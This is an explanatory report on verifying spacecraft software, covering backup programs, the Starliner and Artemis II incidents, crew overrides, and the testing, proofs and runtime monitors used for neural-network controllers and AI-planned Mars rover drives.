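NASA's deep-space rules allow three responses to a software fault. The preferred one is a different system that can take over completely, which may include separately written software. If there is enough time before the fault becomes dangerous, the team can plan to restart or repair the software. If neither is possible, managers may accept the risk with a specific justification. In the rules, "blackout zones" are phases of flight in which a software failure would become catastrophic before anything could correct it.

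During launch and re-entry, four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran the same main program from IBM, while a fifth ran a simpler backup from Rockwell. An astronaut could hand control to the backup with a button on the control stick. No crew had to do so in 135 missions, so the Shuttle's flight record provides little evidence of how well the handover would have worked in an emergency.

The second program also introduced faults. On April 10, 1981, NASA called off the first Shuttle launch because the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four. A timing error caused the failure, and it had about a one-in-67 chance of appearing each time the computers started up. Testers would have needed about 200 start-ups for a 95% chance of seeing it. Remote Agent's deadlock also depended on timing, but the Shuttle fault existed only because two different programs had to work together.

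Orion similarly has a simpler, separately developed backup program on a different kind of computer. Some backups need very little software. If the main attitude control fails on the Russian Soyuz, the capsule can make a ballistic entry, spinning as it descends, which is rougher and less accurate than a normal entry. NASA notes that a ballistic entry brought the Expedition 6 crew home from the space station, though they landed short of the target and recovery teams did not know exactly where they were. It worked again on Expedition 15.

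Engineers disagree about how much protection a second full program gives. If two programs each fail on one flight in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the experimenters ran each program on a million inputs. More than one program failed on 1,255 of those inputs, and eight programs failed together on two of them. Programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

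Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of the method, and his colleagues objected that the students had not followed the strict development rules the method needs. Better rules might reduce shared mistakes, but they cannot remove a mistake both teams inherit from the project. Schiaparelli's project wrongly assumed that the rotation sensor would report being at its limit for only 15 milliseconds, and a second team would probably have worked from the same assumption.

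Backups can still be useful despite the experiment's result. Suppose that one in ten of the conditions that make the main program fail also makes the backup fail. Both then fail on one flight in 10,000, which is 100 times the independent estimate but a tenth of the failure rate without a backup. A team that claims credit for a second program should therefore estimate the overlap, for example by running both on the same hard cases. A simpler backup built on a different principle, such as the ballistic entry, is likely to share fewer mistakes with the main program than a second version of that program would.

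### Starliner's wrong clock

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to take NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital test launched without a crew on December 20, 2019. Starliner copied the time from its rocket before the rocket had set its mission clock for the final countdown, so the capsule's clock was wrong by 11 hours. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its software therefore followed the schedule for a different part of the mission. It missed the burn that should have put the capsule into a stable orbit and wasted propellant by holding an unnecessarily precise orientation.

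Controllers had trouble getting commands through to Starliner. They eventually raised its orbit, but it no longer had enough propellant to reach the station. A vital function had depended on Earth when the link was poor, which requirement 4.3.9 is meant to prevent.

The error prompted engineers to check the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit, and they found a second error in the sequence that would separate the capsule from its service module before re-entry. The software would have fired the module's thrusters in the wrong pattern, which could have pushed the module back into the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before the landing on December 22. NASA concluded that action from the ground had saved the vehicle in both cases.

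Boeing had tested the mission in separate pieces. The launch simulation stopped when the capsule left the rocket, and the next simulation began with a correct clock, so each could pass even though the handover between them was wrong. A continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, but the clock error would have shown up within minutes of separation. The tests that might have caught the second error used a simulated service module instead of the real hardware.

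NASA and Boeing's joint review had made 80 recommendations by July 2020, including 21 on testing and simulation. One was to run a complete rehearsal of the mission before every flight, with as much real flight hardware as possible. The two faults were easier to find than those in DART or Schiaparelli, because no parachute or sensor had behaved unexpectedly and the team needed no new knowledge about space.

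Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. Wilmore flew by hand for part of the approach while controllers worked to restore thrusters, and the capsule then docked automatically. NASA could not predict with enough confidence how the thrusters would behave on the way home, so it sent Starliner back empty in September. The capsule landed safely in New Mexico under software control. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

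The safe landing did not prove the decision wrong. Suppose engineers had put the chance of losing the capsule at one in 50. A safe landing would still have been by far the most likely result, but few people would accept that risk for a crew with another way home. The evidence was enough to fly the vehicle empty but not with people aboard.

### Artemis II

NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon in Orion from April 1 to April 10, 2026. On the first day, the pilot, Victor Glover, steered the capsule by hand for nearly an hour while practising close manoeuvres. He told controllers that it "flies very nicely" and was very precise, according to Astronomy's *Artemis 2 launch coverage*. This is good evidence that manual control worked for a trained, prepared pilot in a healthy vehicle, but the flight did not test a sudden takeover from faulty software.

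The crew was due to fly by hand again on the way home, but managers cancelled the exercise to make time for a propulsion system test (Ars Technica, 2026, *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry*). Glover later thanked NASA for letting him fly the capsule and said he was still "blown away by that trust" (David, 2026, *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*).

A false alarm was the most revealing event for automation. On April 2, Orion was due to fire its main engine for nearly six minutes to leave Earth orbit. Smithsonian Magazine's *It’s Almost ‘All Systems Go’ for Artemis 2* explains that this burn would commit the crew to a nine-day journey. CBS News' *Artemis II crew clears Earth orbit, heads for the moon* (2026) puts the burn at 7:49 p.m. Eastern, at the low point of the orbit, so the crew could not start it half an hour late.

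About 15 minutes before the burn, the crew received a warning that the cabin might be leaking. Glover said the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). Controllers saw that the cabin pressure was stable, and the burn went ahead on time. Flight director Judd Frieling later called the warning a "false indication" and said the team quickly knew there was no leak, as JOE.ie reported.

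Treating the false alarm as a real leak could have ended the mission, but dismissing a real leak could have left four people in a leaking capsule for nine days. A rough calculation shows why the pressure reading mattered so much. Suppose a real leak occurs before the burn on one flight in 10,000 and a false warning on one in 100. A warning then has about a 1% chance of being real. If the pressure looks stable in 99% of false alarms but only 1% of real leaks, a stable reading lowers that chance to about one in 10,000. This calculation holds only if the warning and the pressure reading do not depend on the same sensor or program.

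NASA requires a crewed vehicle to detect faults and alert the crew, but the requirement sets no limit on false alarms. It should set one, at least for the minutes before an irreversible decision. A test could inject false warnings at different times before the burn and measure how late the team can still resolve them. The preparation included broadly similar cases. Smithsonian Magazine describes a rehearsal in which controllers faced several potentially catastrophic problems as they neared the decision to fire the engine. The Canadian Space Agency's *Artemis II astronauts simulate cabin leak* (2025) shows two of the crew practising for a leak in a mock-up of Orion.

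The commander, Reid Wiseman, also described smoke detectors going off and a tense few minutes before mission control stepped in (Starlust's *Artemis II in retrospect*). People on Earth helped to resolve the leak scare, and apparently the smoke alarm too. A crew near Mars would have to resolve such alarms alone, because an answer from Earth could take 44 minutes to arrive.

### Do crews make automation safer?

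NASA's requirements assume that in many situations a crew improves the performance of the whole system, so astronauts should have control wherever it could prevent a catastrophe or an abort. NASA gives the example of Apollo 12 in 1969. Lightning knocked out the instruments during launch, and quick action by trained people saved the mission. Jim Bridenstine, who led NASA during Starliner's 2019 test, argued that astronauts on board could have taken over and might still have reached the station. They would have seen that the burn had not started and would not have needed the radio link.

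That argument does not apply to Starliner's second error. A collision just after separation would have left a crew very little time to understand what was happening. Engineers on the ground prevented it by reading the code hours beforehand.

The opposing view is that a crew adds a new source of failure. In October 2014, a co-pilot of SpaceShipTwo, a commercial spaceplane, unlocked the vehicle's movable tail too early during a test flight. Air pressure forced the tail up, the vehicle broke apart and the co-pilot died. US accident investigators found that the builder had not protected against this single mistake. A simple program could have kept the tail locked until the vehicle was going fast enough, the kind of barrier that requirement 4.3.3 calls for.

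Bainbridge (1983) objected more generally in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the work they know how to describe and leave people with the rest, including rare emergencies. The better the automation becomes, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. By this argument, an override that works in a test with a recently trained crew may be less reliable after six months in which the software has done all the flying.

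Flight records cannot settle the dispute, because crewed and uncrewed vehicles differ in almost everything, including funding and testing. The cases do suggest that each side is partly right. People helped on Apollo 12 and on Starliner's approach in 2024, where they had information the software lacked and enough time to use it. They are a poor safeguard against faults that unfold in two seconds. An override should therefore count in a safety case only for the phases of flight in which tests have shown that a crew can use it in time.

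## Can onboard software that learns be verified?

Engineers can verify some aspects of onboard software that learns. They can prove some properties of a small neural network, use simulations to estimate how often it fails, and have a simpler program take over before the network exceeds a limit. In 2025, learned components turned a small satellite, suggested paths for a robot on the International Space Station, and helped another satellite aim its camera. In all three cases, conventional software or precomputed tables restricted what the learned component could do.

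These components learned on the ground and did not change while they ran in space, so engineers could test the version that flew. Software that kept learning in orbit would change slightly with every update, so earlier tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves.

### What changes when behaviour comes from training

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well.

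A small neural network controls the orientation of the German satellite InnoCube. Its 39 inputs include the pointing error, the rotation rates and the reaction wheel speeds (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*). Three layers of 64 neurons each turn these into three outputs, one command for each wheel. A fully connected network of this size has about 11,000 adjustable numbers. Engineers did not choose their values, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them, so a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it.

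Instead of specifying each response, the team wrote a reward function, which scored the network's behaviour during training. The network earned most when the satellite was within about 1 degree of its target and turning slowly. It lost points for moving away from the target. To discourage fast turns, the team also subtracted a penalty for each axis:

5 × max(0, |*ω*| − 10)²

Here *ω* is the rotation rate in degrees per second. The penalty is zero up to 10 degrees per second and reaches 20 points at 12, which discourages fast turns but does not forbid them. Training improves the total score, and a rare violation hardly lowers it, so a good score does not prove that the satellite will never exceed its safety limit of 20 degrees per second. The team also penalized abrupt changes in the commands, in case the network learned to score well by switching the wheels violently back and forth.

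Engineers can learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage. A single calculation can run every line of the network's code, and a network with random weights would achieve the same coverage as a trained one.

The network may also receive inputs unlike those in its training. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to work well between their training examples but fail beyond them. The team therefore varied the satellite's resistance to turning by ±15% during training, exaggerated the sensor noise and started some turns with the satellite already rotating. This prepares a network only for the variations its developers thought to include.

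### Proofs about small networks

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*)  
*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x* − 0.5)  
*y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>

An engineer wants to prove that the output *y* never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method calculates the range of each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 1 for *y*. The true maximum is 0.5, so the property holds, but this bound is too high to prove it. The bound combines the highest value of *h*<sub>1</sub> with the lowest value of *h*<sub>2</sub>, which never occur for the same *x*.

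The engineer can tighten the estimate by splitting the input range. For *x* up to 0.5, the second neuron is always 0, so *y* is at most 0.5. The engineer can cut the rest into five pieces, each 0.1 wide. Between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, *h*<sub>1</sub> is at most 0.7 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is at least 0.1, so *y* is at most 0.6. The other four pieces give the same limit, so six short calculations complete the proof.

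Splitting each of InnoCube's 39 inputs into ten pieces would create 10<sup>39</sup> combinations. Practical tools calculate tighter ranges and split only where necessary, but the computation still grows quickly with the size of the network. Researchers have completed such proofs for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but those networks had only five inputs and a few hundred neurons.

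A limit on the output is also the easiest property to enforce without a proof, because ordinary code can cap any command that is too large. It is harder to prove that the satellite never turns too fast, since that depends on how the wheels respond to a long series of commands. The proof would need a model of the wheels, and InnoCube's wheels behaved in ways its simulator did not include. Nobody has an exact formula for which patterns of pixels show a cloud or a boulder, which engineers would need before they could prove that a network recognises them correctly.

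### Statistical tests in simulation

Engineers can test a network without understanding its weights. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 independent simulated turns without a violation would rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above 0.01% in the simulator. Retraining the network restarts the count, as a repair does for ordinary software. Training runs give no such bound because the weights keep changing. This is true even of InnoCube's final round of training, which lasted a billion steps, or nearly 32 simulated years.

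InnoCube shows how much the choice of requirement matters. The team simulated seven turns that the satellite had also made in orbit. In the simulator, the network came within 1 degree of the target in under 40 seconds every time. In orbit, its fastest turn took 44 seconds. The network reached the required accuracy every time in both settings, but it would have met a 40-second limit only in simulation.

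### How early must a monitor act?

A runtime monitor is a simple program that checks a complex one, such as a neural network, and triggers a safe response when a rule is broken or about to be. It can hand control to a basic controller that engineers have verified in the usual way. Engineers then don't need to fully understand how the network works, as long as the monitor and the fallback can handle the worst it could do.

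Suppose a satellite's telescope must point at least 30 degrees away from the Sun. If the network turns it too close to that limit, a simple controller stops the turn. The monitor has to act well before the telescope reaches 30 degrees because the satellite cannot stop instantly.

Let *ω* be the speed at which the telescope approaches the Sun, *a* the greatest acceleration the wheels can produce, and *t* the longest delay before the fallback starts to brake. In the worst case, the network accelerates towards the Sun throughout the delay. The telescope covers *ωt* + *at*²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of *ω* + *at*. Braking from that speed takes another (*ω* + *at*)²/2*a*. Adding the two distances and a sensor error *e* gives the margin the monitor needs:

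*ω*²/2*a* + 2*ωt* + *at*² + *e*

If the wheels can change the speed by 0.1 degrees per second every second, the delay is 2 seconds and the sensor error is 1 degree, the results are:

| Speed towards the Sun | Margin needed | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees per second | 4.7 degrees | 34.7 degrees |
| 1 degree per second | 10.4 degrees | 40.4 degrees |
| 2 degrees per second | 29.4 degrees | 59.4 degrees |
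| 4 degrees per second | 97.4 degrees | 127.4 degrees |

A monitor that acted only when the telescope was 30 degrees from the Sun could let a turn at 2 degrees per second bring the telescope within 1.6 degrees of the Sun, even with a perfect sensor. But a monitor that acts earlier may interrupt turns that the network was about to stop by itself. At 4 degrees per second, it would interrupt turns while the telescope still pointed away from the Sun. A lower speed limit would avoid most of these interruptions.

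The monitor also needs reliable information. DART's collision-avoidance software failed because it used the same wrong position as the rest of the spacecraft, so the telescope's monitor should have its own Sun sensor. A network that pointed the telescope at random parts of the sky away from the Sun might never trigger the monitor, so engineers would still have to test whether the network pointed the telescope at the correct targets.

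### InnoCube's neural controller

InnoCube weighs 4.2 kilograms and reached orbit in January 2025. On October 30, 2025, its network turned the satellite for the first time, taking 114 seconds to come within 1 degree of the target. Djebko and colleagues describe this as the first time an AI-based controller had oriented a spacecraft in orbit.

After the team uploaded the network, operators tightened the limits on wheel speed, torque and rotation rate. The team had trained the network without these limits, so they trained it further before the main tests in December. The table compares the network's results with those of InnoCube's conventional controller, which calculates each command directly from the pointing error and the rotation rate.

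| Test series | Measure | Network, simulated | Network, in orbit | Conventional controller, in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them the same | Came within 1 degree | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| | Average time when successful | 34 seconds | 66 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Six different turns | Came within 1 degree | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| | Average time when successful | 50 seconds | 87 seconds | 106 seconds |

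The comparison between the two methods was unfair because engineers had hand-tuned the conventional controller for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was 17 degrees. The team presents that controller's results as a reference, and more careful tuning might have closed much of the gap.

The stronger result is that the network coped with faults absent from its training. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. Wheels also sometimes failed to respond at low speeds, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. On December 8, one wheel stopped responding twice during a turn, and the network reached its target once the wheel recovered.

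The paper describes 15 turns that the final network made in orbit, all successful. Even if these were independent and typical, they would rule out only failure rates above about 18%. The satellite measured its orientation only by adding up gyroscope readings, so any drift in the gyroscopes would have affected both the control of the turns and their scoring.

A monitor called the Safety Cage ran in parallel with the network. If a wheel or the satellite turned too fast, the monitor would switch off the active controller and leave the satellite idle. InnoCube can tumble safely because it has solar panels on all its long sides. The telescope in the earlier example would need an active fallback, because an idle satellite keeps turning. At 1 degree per second, the telescope would drift from 40 degrees to the 30-degree limit in ten seconds.

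The Safety Cage never had to intervene, which is an encouraging sign for the network, but the flight therefore did not test whether the monitor could stop a dangerous turn in time. Djebko and colleagues call for research on formal verification to complement the monitor.

### A learned first guess on the space station

On February 13, 2025, researchers tested a different arrangement on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the space station. A network suggested a path, and a conventional program corrected it. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) explains that the program takes a rough path, normally a straight line, and improves it step by step until it meets limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. A better first guess should save time, so the team trained the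 network on about 13,000 paths that the same program had already computed.

Astrobee flew 18 trajectories, and the researchers compared the two kinds of first guess on the same tasks. The obstacles existed only in software.

| Task | Average time from a straight line | Average time from the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Moving without turning | 8.3 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| Moving and turning | 2.6 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
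| Avoiding obstacles like those in training | 14.3 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Avoiding unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 seconds | 12.7 seconds |

When the obstacles were unfamiliar, the network often produced a path straight through them. The conventional program then had to repair the path, which took longer but prevented a collision. The learning helped only when the obstacles resembled those in training.

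This design makes verification much easier, because engineers can check the final path against written limits without knowing how the network chose its first guess. The check still depends on knowing where the obstacles and the robot are. In parts of the station with few visual features, Astrobee's estimate of its position drifted even when its planned path was good. The program that computes the final path can also fail to find a solution, so the robot needs a safe response for that case. Banerjee and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar tasks and starting from the straight line instead of the network's guess. Here the detector would mainly save time, but it could improve safety in a system where no conventional program refines the network's output.

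### A satellite that looks ahead

CogniSAT-6, a small satellite launched in March 2024, used a network to avoid photographing clouds. It tilted its camera up to 50 degrees forward, photographed the ground ahead and had 60 to 90 seconds to choose a target before passing over. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, describe the steps:

1. A network marks the clouds in the forward image.
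2. Ordinary code calculates how cloudy each strip of ground is.
3. It finds the least cloudy group of neighbouring strips that fits in one picture.
4. It looks up the matching camera angle in a table calculated on the ground.

The table limits the satellite to angles that engineers have already calculated. If the network mistakes snow for cloud, the satellite may photograph the wrong place, but it can still choose only one of those angles. Engineers could therefore check every possible command without predicting how the network would label every image.

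The satellite had flight-tested this system eight times by August 29, 2025. The team reports successful demonstrations but no error rate for the cloud network, so the tests are better evidence that the steps fit in the available time than that the network recognises clouds accurately. Before these tests, the satellite had run networks for detecting clouds, water and heat more than 30 times, according to JPL (2025). One run estimated that 21% of an area near Valencia was flooded.

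The flights also showed that the colours in the network's input images no longer lined up at such a steep angle, because the camera recorded them one after another. The first networks relied on several colours, so the team switched to one that needed only a single greyscale band. More tests on ordinary images taken from directly overhead would not have exposed this problem.

### The Mars drives planned by Claude

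Perseverance's drives on December 8 and 10, 2025, used a much larger learned system, but it ran on Earth. Engineers at JPL gave Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, orbital images, slope data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then chose waypoints, where the rover takes up its next instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

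JPL then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow passage, ground-level photographs showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images, so the drivers divided the route there into shorter segments. Anthropic says Claude had not seen those photographs, although JPL states that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

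People approved a finished plan before the rover received it, so this was not onboard autonomy. That order also made a thorough check possible, because the commands were fixed, the engineers had powerful computers and time to use them, and the rover stayed parked until they were satisfied. They had to show that two particular routes were safe, which is much easier than showing that Claude would always produce safe routes. If Claude had run on the rover and changed the route during a drive, engineers could not have reviewed each change before the rover followed it.

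The simulator could check a route only against the terrain in its data, so the drivers' extra photographs mattered. JPL's engineers estimate that the method could halve route-planning time. The estimate is based on two drives, and Anthropic, which published it, has an interest in the result.

Between waypoints, the rover's onboard navigation program, AutoNav, photographs the ground while driving, maps hazards and steers around them. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that Perseverance had covered more than 45 kilometres by October 11, 2026, over 90% of it with AutoNav. The same division of work could suit later missions, with a large model on Earth proposing routes and a smaller program on the rover responding to hazards.

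### What the European handbook asks for

Brauer (2021) explained in *Handbook* that engineers could not verify AI for critical uses under Europe's ECSS space standards, because the software quality requirements assumed predictable control programs. A working group began writing guidance that year, and ECSS published it in November 2024.

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives guidelines for selecting, preparing and validating data, for training and testing a model, and for using the model inside a "safety cage". Data needs this attention because an error in it can have the same effect as an error in a conventional program's requirements. For example, if the training images contain no snow, testers who use images from the same collection will not discover that the network mistakes snow for cloud.

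InnoCube's team used the handbook's safety cage for its monitor. They first analysed how the controller could fail and how serious each failure would be, then set limits to prevent the worst outcomes. The handbook focuses on methods that learn from collected data, but InnoCube's network learned by trial and error in a simulator. For such a network, engineers would have to apply the handbook's advice on data to the simulator and reward function.

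A handbook supports ECSS standards but does not set binding requirements. ECSS (2025) also lists a standard for engineering, verifying and validating machine-learning software, which customers could write into contracts. ESA has sponsored a project to try out verification methods on anomaly detection in satellite data, camera-based navigation and Earth observation.

### Should learned components have safety-critical roles?

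The best argument for using neural networks is that some tasks are very hard to write rules for. Nobody can list every appearance of a boulder or a cloud, so a hand-written program may be less safe than a network, even if engineers can read every line. InnoCube also showed that a network can tolerate hardware problems its designers did not model. A network's running time is also more predictable. InnoCube's network takes about 38 milliseconds per decision, and the amount of calculation barely changes with the input, whereas Remote Agent's planner could run out of time on a difficult problem.

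Critics can answer that a monitor works best where a network is least necessary. If a simple controller can always keep the spacecraft safe, it may be good enough to do the whole job, and if it can't, the monitor has no safe controller to switch to. This objection is weaker for a telescope, where a basic controller can stop a turn but a network might point more accurately or save energy. It is much stronger for a landing, because a network can mistake a boulder for flat ground without breaking any simple limit on speed or angle. A few seconds before touchdown, there may be no time to find another site, and a crew could help only if they saw the mistake early enough.

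The flight record is also far too short for such a role. All three demonstrations in 2025 involved small, uncrewed machines, and a mistake would probably have led to a poor image, a slower path or a tumbling satellite that could recover. The demonstrations support using learned components where conventional software can check each result or safely take over. For a landing or a crewed vehicle, a team would also need an independent way to detect a wrong but plausible output, such as a radar that measures ground the network has classified as flat.
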